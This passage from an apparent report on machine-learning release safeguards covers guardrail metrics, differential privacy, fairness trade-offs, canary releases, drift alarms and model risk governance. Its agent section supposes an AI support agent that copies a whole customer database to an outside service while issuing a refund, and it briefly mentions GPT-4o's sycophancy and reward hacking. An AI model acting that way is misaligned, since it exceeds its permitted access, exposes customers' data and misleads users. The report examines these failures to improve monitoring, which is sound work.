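The easier rule approves a change that could be very harmful and blocks one that is almost certainly trivial. Non-inferiority tests avoid this mistake but often need very large samples. Alcain and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore suggest calculating the expected loss in the last row, which averages over the plausible effects and counts any gain as zero:

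expected loss = s × φ(m ÷ s) − m × Φ(−m ÷ s)

Here m is the estimated change, s is its standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

In a sample of 17 past experiments, an expert committee had approved 14 and blocked three. A threshold of 1% reproduced all 17 decisions, but the researchers had chosen it to fit them. When they left out each case in turn, the rule missed one of the three blocks. Matching the committee's decisions also doesn't show that those decisions were right.

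### The cost of more guardrails

As with checks on many subgroups, each extra guardrail adds a chance of a false alarm. If any significant fall blocks a launch, and each of m independent tests gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless launches:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

For 20 guardrails, this is again 64%. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) found a median of four guardrails in 1,296 Spotify experiments, which would give 19%. The metrics within each experiment were almost uncorrelated, so treating them as independent is reasonable in this case.

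The company can bring the overall false alarm rate for 20 guardrails back to about 5% by setting the rate for each test at 0.25%. But a test that would have caught a given harm 80% of the time will then catch it only 37% of the time, unless the company runs a larger experiment.

Each added non-inferiority test also makes a launch harder to approve, because every test must pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, ten independent tests will all pass only 11% of the time. By the formula of Schultzberg and colleagues, guaranteeing an 80% chance overall would require a 98% chance for each test, which takes more than twice as many users. Extra guardrails make the company reject more good changes, but they don't make a bad launch more likely, since each one adds a condition for launching.

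Some companies have people review the changes that guardrail metrics flag. At Airbnb, guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month and reviewers stopped about five of them, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). The other 20 may have been false alarms, or Airbnb may have accepted some harm for a larger gain. *AgentX* (2026) describes a recommendation system that AI agents improve largely by themselves, but a human still reviews any change that breaches a guardrail.

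Spotify treats guardrails similarly. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) writes that guardrails "force the conversation" and that people make the decision. The 42% is poor evidence of how much harm guardrails prevent, because Rydberg first attributes all of these rollbacks to guardrails but later counts among them changes that merely failed to improve their target.

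### How much of privacy fits in a number?

The concerns on Lorica's list are harder to add as metrics than sales, complaints or listening time, which are easy to count. Of these concerns, privacy has the most developed mathematics.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect what a system reveals. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set of outputs S:

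P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a lender wants to know how many of its customers gamble. Each customer's phone reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A gambler is then three times as likely as a non-gambler to send a "yes", so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. If 10% of customers gamble, the share of "yes" reports will be:

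0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30%

The lender can work back from 30% to 10% without knowing which individuals gamble. But this estimate is less precise than one from truthful reports, and the lender needs about nine times as many customers to make it equally accurate.

A company can therefore set a limit on ε as it would on any other harm, but somebody has to choose the limit. At ε = 5, an output can be 148 times as likely with one person's record as with another's. Protection is also weaker for groups, because the guarantee for k people together is only kε. For a family of four who all gamble, the factor of 3 in the lender's survey becomes 3⁴, or 81.

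Differential privacy does not cover some privacy harms. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) notes that it protects someone only as far as withholding one user's data would. If Ana tells three friends about an illness and they mention it in their messages, removing Ana's own messages from the training data does not remove her secret. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) adds that even a differentially private model becomes more vulnerable to attacks that infer personal details as it overfits its training data. Choosing a value of ε also does not settle whether the lender should ask customers about gambling.

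Buyers can also find a supplier's guarantee hard to interpret. NIST, the US standards agency, calls differential privacy relatively mature but says a lack of standards makes it harder to adopt and use well. It published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), to help organisations judge suppliers' claims.

### Security and explanations

Security is harder to measure because attackers can adapt. Suppose a fraud system blocks 99 of 100 known methods of attack. If thieves chose among them at random, 1% of attempts would succeed. Once they discover the method that works, they will all use it, and nearly every attempt will succeed until the company notices. The 99% score is therefore a poor guide to whether the next attack will succeed. A company can instead measure how long skilled testers take to break in, which allows for some adaptation,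 but the result depends on the testers' skill and on which attacks they think to try.

Explainability has no agreed measure. An explanation should match what the model did and be understandable to the person who receives it, but these aims can conflict. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant mainly because of a complicated pattern in their spending. The explanation "Your income is too low" would be clear but false, while an accurate one might run to several pages. If the lender scores explanations by how helpful customers find them, the false one may score higher. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, mention the danger that an algorithm will learn to give appealing explanations instead of accurate ones.

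A lack of explanations can do damage even when a system passes its other tests. After complaints that the Apple Card gave men higher credit limits than their wives, investigators found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. But customers lost trust in the bank because it could not at first explain its decisions and its customer service was poor, according to Flanagan, Das and colleagues (2025) in *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs*.

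### Why fairness criteria conflict

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* cites a list of more than 20 fairness metrics. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied met one simple criterion, leaving characteristics such as race out of the model, but still disadvantaged Black patients. Other criteria compare results between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines four of these for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

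| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of people the tool flags as high-risk |
| Calibration | The share who reoffend among people with the same score |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flagged people who reoffend |
| Error rate balance | Both the false positive rate and the false negative rate |

All four sound reasonable, but a tool usually cannot satisfy the last two together. To see why, let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let FPR and FNR be its false positive and false negative rates. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

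FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − FNR)

Suppose precision is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.2 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and only a fifth of group B does. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffend, and the tool flags them | 400 | 160 |
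| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, but the tool flags them | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be on the high-risk list as one in group B. The company could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but the tool would then miss 80% of the people in group A who reoffend. If both groups instead had a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%, precision would be 94% in group A and 80% in group B, so a flagged person in group A would be more likely to reoffend than one in group B. Better predictions can shrink these gaps, but precision and error rates can both be equal across the groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the flags are never wrong.

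This conflict lay behind a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova analysed records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. By the formula, equal precision and equal false negative rates would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The tool also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the White ones, which widened the gap.

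Choosing between the criteria means deciding which mistake matters more and who should bear it. If a high-risk rating leads to detention, a false positive takes away someone's freedom, so there is a strong reason to compare false positive rates. When the rating leads to extra support instead, people the tool misses lose out. An employer that has to hire in equal proportions might choose statistical parity, but that criterion would be hard to justify for detention. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The formula is still useful for keeping a company from promising to meet all the criteria at once.

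### What Thomas and Uminsky would add to metrics

Thomas and Uminsky would not expect more metrics to be enough, for reasons beyond these conflicts. Rachel Thomas first made the argument in a blog post, *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019). Besides the familiar points that metrics are proxies, can be gamed and favour the short term, Thomas and Uminsky object to where the data come from. Companies infer what people want from their clicks and time online, recorded on sites designed to be addictive or to steer people's choices. The pair cite a survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, 11% of which used manipulative designs. If a company tracks return visits and session length as well as clicks, all three could reflect compulsion rather than preference.

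One proposed remedy is to use several metrics without combining them into a single score, since several are harder to game at once. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) partly supports this for language models, reporting that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation but that errors the models share can persist. The benefit therefore depends on how different the metrics' errors are. In England, hospitals under pressure to meet a waiting-time target reported seeing 90% of emergency patients within four hours, while only 69% of patients surveyed said that they had waited less than that. A second metric taken from the hospitals' own records might not have revealed this discrepancy.

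Extra metrics can need guardrails of their own. Spotify judges its experiments partly by the share that produce a usable result, including results that lead a team not to launch. *Beyond Winning* puts this share at about 64%, and the share that find an improvement at about 12%. A team could raise the share of usable results by planning to detect only large effects, so Spotify suggests further guardrails for the precision of the results and the number of experiments.

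The second remedy is to combine metrics with qualitative accounts. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that nobody can anticipate everything users will experience, so nobody can know in advance what to measure. This is their best argument against relying on a longer list of metrics. For instance, OpenAI's testers sensed that something was off about the new GPT-4o, although no launch test measured sycophancy.

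Finally, they want the people a system affects to help design its metrics. Judging teachers mainly by pupils' test scores led to cheating in several American states, and Thomas thinks most teachers could have predicted the trouble with it. Involving people early could also bring in those missing from the company's data, such as the residents of a street that a navigation app fills with traffic.

The case studies show convincingly that metrics can fail, but they are much weaker evidence for the remedies. Thomas and Uminsky do not compare organisations that adopted the remedies with others that did not. They also do not say how to decide when the metrics, the testers and the residents disagree. A company that refuses to combine its metrics into one score must still decide whether to launch the change, so somebody has to weigh the metrics against each other.

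### Rating the ways a metric can fail

Flanagan and colleagues, most of them at the American bank BNY, treat the metric as a source of risk. Banks often judge language models with both automatic scores and experts' ratings. Their method lists 13 ways these measures can fail, grouped into five categories, and gives each a probability, an impact and a remedy.

| Category | Example of a failure | Probability | Impact | Remedy |
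|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs drift away from those used to set up the metric | High | High | Automatic drift detection and regular revalidation |
| Model | Small changes to an input greatly alter the score | Low | High | Tests with hostile examples |
| Process and annotation | Experts score too generously to speed up approval | Medium | High | Blind review and rotating reviewers |
| Governance and compliance | Staff leave and nobody remembers why the bank chose the metric | High | High | Written reasons and regular handovers |
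| Ethics and reputation | The metric underrates outputs for some groups | Medium | High | Audits for unequal effects |

The list covers failures that a purely statistical review would miss. Two of the three failures that the method rates high on both probability and impact concern missing documentation and departing staff. A team could use the list as a checklist before trusting a new metric.

The ratings have little evidence behind them. Experts at the bank assigned them based on its own projects, and Flanagan and colleagues report no incident counts and no test of whether teams that used the method caught more failures. Ten of the 13 are rated high impact, so the impact rating does little to help a team decide where to start. The method also relies on the kind of expert judgement whose weaknesses it lists. Another bank could reasonably borrow the categories, but it should replace the ratings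 with its own records as it gathers them.

### Which concerns can metrics carry?

Metrics work best for harms that people can define, observe quickly and count without creating an incentive to cheat. Response times, crashes and error rates for known groups mostly meet these conditions, and a company that sets limits on them will probably do better than one that relies on impressions. Metrics work less well for rare, severe losses, because the test data may contain none.

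Metrics can cover only part of privacy and fairness. A company can enforce a limit on the privacy parameter ε, or on the gap between two groups' false positive rates, far more consistently than a committee could. But people first have to decide whether to collect the data, how small ε should be and which fairness criterion to apply. Optimisation cannot make these decisions, because ranking the options would require another criterion.

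Security and explainability scores work better as warnings than as targets. A company has good reason to hold back a release that scores poorly, but a good score may mean only that the testers missed an attack or that customers liked a false explanation. *Building less-flawed metrics* accepts that metrics cannot deal effectively with every problem, and recommends that a company rethink what it uses them for before abandoning them.

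## Which checks belong before, during and after a release?

A limit on crashes, response times or errors is useful only if the company checks it while there is still time to act. Some faults are visible in stored data, others appear only in live traffic, and a few take weeks to show up in outcomes. Before release, engineers therefore validate the data, test the model and its pipeline, and run the new model alongside the old one. They then release it to a small share of users and monitor it afterwards with a fallback ready.

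Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* (2025) describes safeguards that the ride-hailing company introduced in the first half of 2025 to cover every stage of a release. Uber has thousands of models in production, retrains many of them daily or weekly, and makes more than 15 million predictions per second at peak times. Many of the safeguards resemble tests that Breck, Cai and colleagues had recommended to teams at Google in *The ML Test Score* (2017).

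### Checking the data

Data validation compares incoming data with a schema, a written list of what each field should contain. A schema might require an adult's height to be between one and ten feet, for example. Uber's pipelines automatically check for wrong data types, shifts in distribution and changes in the number of distinct values. Uber also requires teams to mark missing values as missing instead of replacing them with a placeholder. That rule would have exposed the fault in the streaming example, where a failed join filled users' activity with zeros.

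These checks catch impossible values but can miss plausible ones that are wrong. Zero is a legitimate value for a subscriber who played nothing last month, so a range check would also accept a zero recorded by mistake. A check on the share of zeros would catch a jump from 5% to 50%, but probably not a rise from 5% to 6%. A change in another system can also alter what a field means. If a shop starts including tax in the prices it sends, every amount still looks normal. Breck and colleagues recommend that teams follow the announcements of every system they take data from, and make sure its owners know who uses the data. Several Google teams had assumed that the larger service supplying their data would find any problems, although it might not check what the smaller teams needed.

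Another common fault is training-serving skew, in which the training code and the live code calculate the same input differently. For example, a fraud model's training code might average each customer's spending over the previous 30 days, while the live code averages it over the current calendar month. On the second of the month, the live figure would cover only two days, yet both programs could pass their own tests. To detect this, the team can log a sample of live inputs, recalculate them with the training code and check that the values are identical. Breck and colleagues called this perhaps the most important of their tests and the least implemented, even though such errors had caused problems for many Google teams. Uber now makes this comparison as part of its live monitoring.

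### Testing the model and its pipeline

The next tests check whether the trained model is good enough to go live. Breck and colleagues recommend measuring its quality for each important group of cases as well as overall. They suggest both an absolute limit on errors and a limit on how much worse a new version may be than the last. A team needs both, because a model that loses half a point of accuracy at each weekly retraining will pass a one-point limit every time and still be five points worse after ten weeks. The absolute limit would block its release once it made too many errors.

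An integration test runs the entire pipeline, from assembling the data to serving predictions, and catches faults that arise between stages. Uber also tests candidate models on historical production data and enforces a strict limit on each model's response time. All of these tests depend on somebody having anticipated the failure or seen it before.

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 machine learning engineers. Ten described studying live failures and adding similar cases to their test data. At one small company, three people met every week to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected more examples like them. This protects users against repeats of known failures, but a new kind of failure has to happen once before the tests cover it.

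*The ML Test Score* rates such practices using 28 tests, seven each for data, models, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four subtotals, so a team with 7 points for data, 6 for its model, 5 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring scores 1. According to the paper, a system with that score may have "serious holes in reliability". A score above 3 suits critical systems.

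Interviews with 36 Google teams showed that even experienced engineers had gaps in their testing. No test on the checklist was in use at more than 80% of the teams. One team discovered that a thousand-line file producing its model's inputs had no tests. Another realised it would not notice if its worldwide service began giving poor predictions in a single country. The checklist helped these teams find omissions, but Breck and colleagues did not measure whether teams with higher scores had fewer failures. They checked the scoring bands only against people's impressions of Google's systems.

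### Shadow running

In shadow running, the new model receives the same live cases as the current one, but its predictions affect nobody. This exposes faults that tests on stored data cannot, such as slow responses under real traffic or a missing live input. Uber uses shadow running for more than 75% of its critical online use cases and planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025.

Shadow running reveals only some of the new model's mistakes. Suppose the current fraud model blocks 160 of 100,000 payments, and the shadow model would block 150, of which 110 are the same. The shadow model would block 40 payments that the current model lets through. Those payments go ahead, so the team eventually learns how many were fraudulent. But the shadow model would also let through 50 payments that the current model blocks. Unless an investigator calls the cardholders, the team can't tell how many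 of those were fraudulent, so it doesn't know how many more frauds the new model would miss.

Shadow running also can't show how customers or thieves would react to the new decisions. Uber's automatic shadow runs mainly check whether predictions have shifted. A large shift is a useful warning after routine retraining, when little should have changed, but it is less informative for a redesigned model, whose predictions should differ. Teams at Uber can set up their own comparisons with more detailed checks, or run a live experiment instead. The company's scoring system gives full credit for a live experiment, so its coverage figures may include models that never ran in shadow.

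### Releasing to a small share of traffic

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version and increases that share if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a shadow model, a canary makes decisions that affect users, so some of them bear the risk.

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to a new version. Normally 0.1% of requests fail, so the team expects about 10 failures a day. If the new version fails twice as often, it will cause about 20. Both counts vary by chance, so the team has to decide how many failures should trigger a rollback.

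| Failures that trigger a rollback | Harmless releases stopped | Releases with doubled failures stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 21% | 96% |
| 16 or more | 5% | 84% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 53% |

If the team stopped a canary only after 20 failures, it would miss almost half of the releases that double the failure rate. A limit of 16 would catch more of them, but a company that ran 1,000 canaries a month would stop about 50 harmless releases. The team should also compare the canary with the old version over the same hours, because a network problem could raise the failure rate of both.

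A canary can easily miss rarer harms. If the new version seriously harms one user in every 100,000 requests, there is a 90% chance that none of the canary's 10,000 requests will include such a case. After a full release, the harm would occur about ten times a day. The team would have to run the canary for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the old version already caused this harm once in 100,000 requests and the new one doubled the rate, detecting the change as reliably as in the table would take a million requests, or 100 days.

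A canary release, however large, misses harms that are discovered only after it ends, such as fraud that takes weeks to confirm. Like an A/B test, it also misses harm to people who never use the service.

Uber automatically rolls back a release if error rates, response times or processor use exceed their limits. These signals arrive within minutes, so they are suitable for automatic decisions. A model that quickly returned a wrong answer to every request might stay within these limits, so Uber also monitors prediction quality during a release.

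Breck and colleagues found canaries particularly good at catching models that would not load because the live servers were running older code than the training system. They would still prefer to catch such faults in earlier tests, before more work depends on them. Google teams ran canaries mostly when their release software made it easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to do it again.

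### What a drift alarm measures

After the full release, monitoring takes over. Many teams can't measure accuracy straight away, so they watch for changes in the inputs instead. In credit scoring the usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category before and after:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

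*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual interpretation of the population stability index. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

Suppose a company's customers go from 80% old and 20% new to 40% old and 60% new:

PSI = (0.4 − 0.8) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.8) + (0.6 − 0.2) × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72

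A PSI of 0.72 is almost three times the level that counts as substantial. In the earlier example of importance weighting, the same change reduced accuracy from 90% to 80% because the model was worse at predicting new customers. If the model had been right for 90% of both groups, accuracy would have stayed at 90% and the PSI would have been the same. If the mix stayed at 80/20 but old customers began to behave differently, accuracy could fall sharply while the PSI remained at zero.

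The fixed bands also don't account for sample size. With ten categories and only 100 cases in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.2. With a million cases in each, a PSI of 0.00004 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though far too small to matter. PSI also becomes infinite if a category appears in only one sample.

Small categories can dominate the population stability index (PSI). If customers from one country rise from 0.5% to 8% of the total, that country alone adds about 0.21 to the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that such changes can cause false alarms, and proposes turning the PSI into a statistical test with a known error rate. That would help a team decide whether a change is more than chance, but the team would still need outcomes, or at least an estimate of accuracy, to learn whether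 the change matters.

### How much evidence supports monitoring?

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers, preprints and software vendors' websites. Of these, 78 presented a monitoring approach or tool. The table shows how their authors evaluated them.

| Evaluation | Academic publications | Vendors' sites, preprints and similar | Total |
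|---|---|---|---|
| In live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Offline or under controlled conditions | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

The overall figures are low partly because many of the sources are vendors' websites, which rarely report trials. Even among academic publications, only a third of the approaches had a live evaluation. The review excluded approaches that practitioners had neither developed nor used and that showed no sign of real deployment, so purely theoretical proposals don't explain the low share.

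In most sources, monitoring also focused on what was easy to observe. Changes in inputs and predictions were among the most common targets, but only two sources covered changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Such a change can ruin a model without affecting its PSI, and detecting it usually requires labels that arrive late or never. No source covered the whole system, from incoming data to the effect on the business. Finding the cause of a fault across several components was the most frequently reported difficulty, and few tools helped with it.

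Uber's results have similar limits. The company reports that declines in model performance that once went unnoticed for days now surface within hours. If a fault costs €10,000 an hour, for example, finding it after six hours instead of three days would save €660,000. By mid-2025 Uber had also brought more than 75% of its critical models to at least the "Intermediate" level of its safety programme. Its safety score combines the shares of models with recent offline evaluation, shadow running, and active monitoring with alerts, along with how much of the code has tests. These figures measure how widely teams have adopted the safeguards, but Uber publishes no before-and-after count of incidents or losses that would show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

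Many companies take days to find and fix a problem in a live machine learning system. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners, of whom 77% monitored their live systems. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took from three days to over a week. Another 11% neither monitored their systems nor had ever encountered a problem in one, but without monitoring they may have missed problems. Most participants worked in small teams, and 35% lived in Pakistan, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

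### When there are too many alerts

Adding alerts can make monitoring worse. Suppose a team checks each of a model's 200 inputs once a day, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The team will get about two false alarms a day, or 730 a year. If four real faults a year trigger one alert each, only about one alert in 180 will be real, and engineers will soon stop investigating alerts.

Many of the engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed set alerts on every input and prediction. When there were too many false alarms, people silenced the alerts and risked missing a real decline in performance. An engineer at a large company said that about 90% of alerts "aren't immediate", and could recall only one in several years that had required getting up in the night. At another company, new engineers used to panic during their first two turns on call, so new engineers now start by accompanying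 a colleague until they recognise the usual patterns.

Noncritical alerts can still be useful. Experienced engineers preferred to filter alerts themselves because even false alarms helped them understand the state of the system. But that skill is hard to pass on. When the person who set the thresholds leaves, their successor may not know why an alert fires at 3% and not at 5%. One engineer said collecting the measurements was manageable, but nobody knew where to set the thresholds.

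One company was building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. The model could save a lot of time, but it could also hide an important type of alert that tired engineers had learned to ignore. A safer start is to reserve urgent alerts for signals that require immediate action and put the others in a daily report. The team can then review a sample of dismissed alerts and a sample of days without alerts to see what it missed.

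### Rollback and fallback

Rollback works best when the release itself caused the fault. It lets a team restore the service before finding the cause. An automatic rollback can take minutes, whereas diagnosing the fault first may leave users exposed for days.

Rolling back to an earlier version does not help when the new version did not cause the problem. If a supplier's data feed breaks, the earlier version reads the same faulty data. If thieves change their methods, the earlier version is probably even further out of date. Rollback also does not reverse decisions the model has already made, such as Zillow's contracts to buy houses. An earlier version may also share the fault, as when OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that users had already found too flattering.

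In these cases, a company needs a fallback, a simpler way to make the decision that does not depend on the broken part. A fraud team might switch to hand-written rules or send large payments to investigators. Uber requires a fallback plan for each gradual release.

A fallback can hide a problem by keeping the service running. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a system that had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When traffic was heavy, it skipped some of its data and used a simpler model. Response times and error rates stayed healthy while the decisions got worse. The paper gives no figures for this case, but suppose a fraud model catches 60% of frauds and its fallback catches 30%. If the fallback handles 10% of payments, the overall rate falls only to 57%, and the team won't know for weeks. The team can immediately count how many payments go to the fallback,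 so it should set an alert on that share.

### What changes with an AI agent

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Its final answer can be correct even if a step was unsafe. Suppose a customer asks an AI support agent for a €40 refund. The agent refunds the right amount, but it copies the company's entire customer database to an outside service to find the order. A test that checked only the refund would count this as a success.

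The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues therefore treats an agent's steps as something to monitor separately from its answer. The company records each tool the agent used, the information it sent and the result it received. This record can also reveal loops, needless steps and unfinished work. The record may contain customers' private data, so the company needs rules about who can read it and how long to keep it.

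Software can enforce clear-cut rules, such as a ban on exporting the customer database, by checking each action and blocking violations before they happen, whereas a log only records them. Other actions require judgement, and companies often use a second language model to assess them. As in fraud detection, most alerts will be false if unsafe actions are rare enough. Suppose 10 of 10,000 tasks involve an unsafe step, and the second model flags 90% of those tasks and 2% of the safe ones. It will flag 9 unsafe tasks and about 200 safe ones, so a person still has to review the flagged tasks.

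Agents also complicate the earlier stages of a release. A shadow agent must not issue real refunds, but its next step depends on the payment system's reply, so the team has to simulate that reply. In a canary, the team can limit what the agent may do as well as how many customers it serves, for example by giving it read-only access to records at first. Rolling back to an earlier agent won't undo emails or bank transfers that have already been sent.

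There is little evidence yet of how well these methods work. Of the 50 sources on generative AI in the review, 33 were tool vendors' websites. Some vendors report thousands of customers, which shows demand for their tools but not that the tools detect unsafe actions.

Pandey's paper names seven ways agents fail in production and proposes a measure for each. In one failure it describes, a system confidently matched a client to the wrong, nearly identical record. Every later step worked correctly on the wrong client's data, so each passed its own checks, and the error went unnoticed for several days.

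The tests of the proposed measures are much weaker. Pandey, an independent researcher, says that the failures come from real systems but gives no data from them, and lists "No production data" among the paper's limitations. The experiments use artificial records that Pandey designed to resemble the failures. One simulation holds accuracy at 86–88% while the variety of outputs shrinks, so the finding that accuracy misses the problem follows from the set-up. A table shows the new measures detecting all seven failures and standard ones detecting none reliably, but these ratings are Pandey's own judgement.

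The measure for errors that spread from step to step raises an alarm when an early step has low confidence, so it would have missed the error in Pandey's example, where the system was highly confident in the wrong match. Some of the reported scores also disagree with the paper's formula. For a process with one uncertain first step, the formula gives about 0.32, while the paper reports 0.46. A company could reasonably use the seven failures as ideas for its own tests, but it has no good reason yet to rely on the proposed measures.

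### A response plan for one model

An alert is useful only if someone knows what to do about it. The plan below is for a hypothetical fraud model that handles a million payments a day and normally blocks 0.16% of them. Each deadline is how long the owner has to switch to the fallback or, for the change in customer mix, to finish the check.

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | Fallback | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
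| Failed requests in the canary | 16 or more in 10,000 (normally 10) | Engineer on call | Previous version, automatically | 5 minutes |
| Payments with no purchase history | Above 10% for 15 minutes (normally 4%) | Data engineer on call | Rules that don't use purchase history | 30 minutes |
| Share of payments blocked | Above 0.3% or below 0.08% for an hour | Engineer on call | Previous version | 1 hour |
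| Payments handled by the fallback outside a planned switch | Above 2% for 30 minutes | Engineer on call | Investigators check payments above €500 | 2 hours |
| Credible report of serious harm, such as a customer stranded abroad | One report | Head of customer service | Staff release the payment by hand | 1 hour |
| Missed frauds among payments made six weeks ago | Above 0.06% of payments (normally 0.04%) | Fraud manager | Stricter rules for the payment types affected | 1 working day |
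| Change in customer mix | PSI of 0.25 or more over a week | Data scientist | None; keep the model while checking accuracy on recent labelled payments | 5 working days |

The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would set them from its own records. The fallback depends on the likely cause. If purchase histories go missing, for instance, the owner switches to rules, because the previous version of the model would read the same incomplete data. A change in customer mix leads only to a check, because the model may be as accurate as before. If nobody has found the cause by the deadline, the owner switches to the fallback anyway and continues investigating.

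Breck and colleagues advise teams to practise rollbacks when there is no emergency. Every other fallback in the plan needs the same practice, because a set of rules that nobody has used for a year may depend on data that the pipeline no longer supplies.

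## Who should be able to challenge or stop a model?

A response plan specifies who switches a failing model to its fallback, but not who may stop a new model from going live or withdraw one whose figures still look good. Unless a company arranges otherwise, those decisions fall to the people who built the model or whose targets depend on it, and they have reasons to approve it.

### How rewards distort a launch decision

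Suppose a new fraud model would save a company €60,000 this year but has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cost €1 million. The expected loss is €100,000, so the company should hold the model back until someone has looked for the flaw. The manager in charge gets a €5,000 bonus for launching this quarter, and would lose perhaps €20,000 in future pay if the flaw came to light. For the manager, launching is worth €5,000 − 0.1 × €20,000 = €3,000 on average. Even an honest manager has little reason to look for a flaw, because finding one would cost them the bonus.

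Separate reviewers are little use if they can't resist pressure from the people whose model they are reviewing. *Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025) cites the "London Whale" case as one in which traders modified a risk model to reduce the risk it reported. The traders worked for an office of JPMorgan Chase that lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A US Senate subcommittee found that a new version of the model had roughly halved the office's reported risk that January, though the traders' motives are harder to establish. The bank had a separate group that reviewed models, but the bank's own inquiry found some evidence that pressure from the office had hurried the reviewers, who may have overlooked flaws as a result.

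### Which models need the most scrutiny?

American bank regulators have worked out the organisational controls in the most detail. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote the *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It was the standard until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

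SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. Part of this risk is inherent in the model and grows with its complexity, the number of assumptions it needs and the weaknesses of its data. The rest depends on materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for). Even a sound, accurate model can therefore carry high risk if people misuse it, for example by setting credit limits from fraud scores.

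To apply this, a bank needs a list of its models, which the guidance calls an inventory. The one below is invented.

| Model | Named owner | Inherent risk | Exposure | Purpose | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | Head of payments | High; complex, and thieves adapt | €40 million of payments a day | Limiting fraud losses | High |
| Loan losses | Finance director | Low; six inputs and a simple formula | €5 billion of loans | Meeting a regulatory requirement | High |
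| Timing of marketing emails | Marketing manager | High; a large neural network | €200,000 of sales a month | Marketing | Low |

The email model is probably the most complex of the three but needs the least review. Under SR 26-2, a bank may simply record such a model and watch for changes that would make it matter more. The loan model is easy to understand, but a small error in it would affect €5 billion of loans. The named owner is responsible for the model after its developers have moved on. Another column, listing other systems that use the output, would reveal the undeclared consumers that Sculley and colleagues warned about.

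A bank can also use the list to look at its models together. If the fraud and loan models both take customers' incomes from the same data feed, a fault in that feed could distort both. SR 26-2 calls this aggregate risk, and a bank that reviewed each model separately could miss it.

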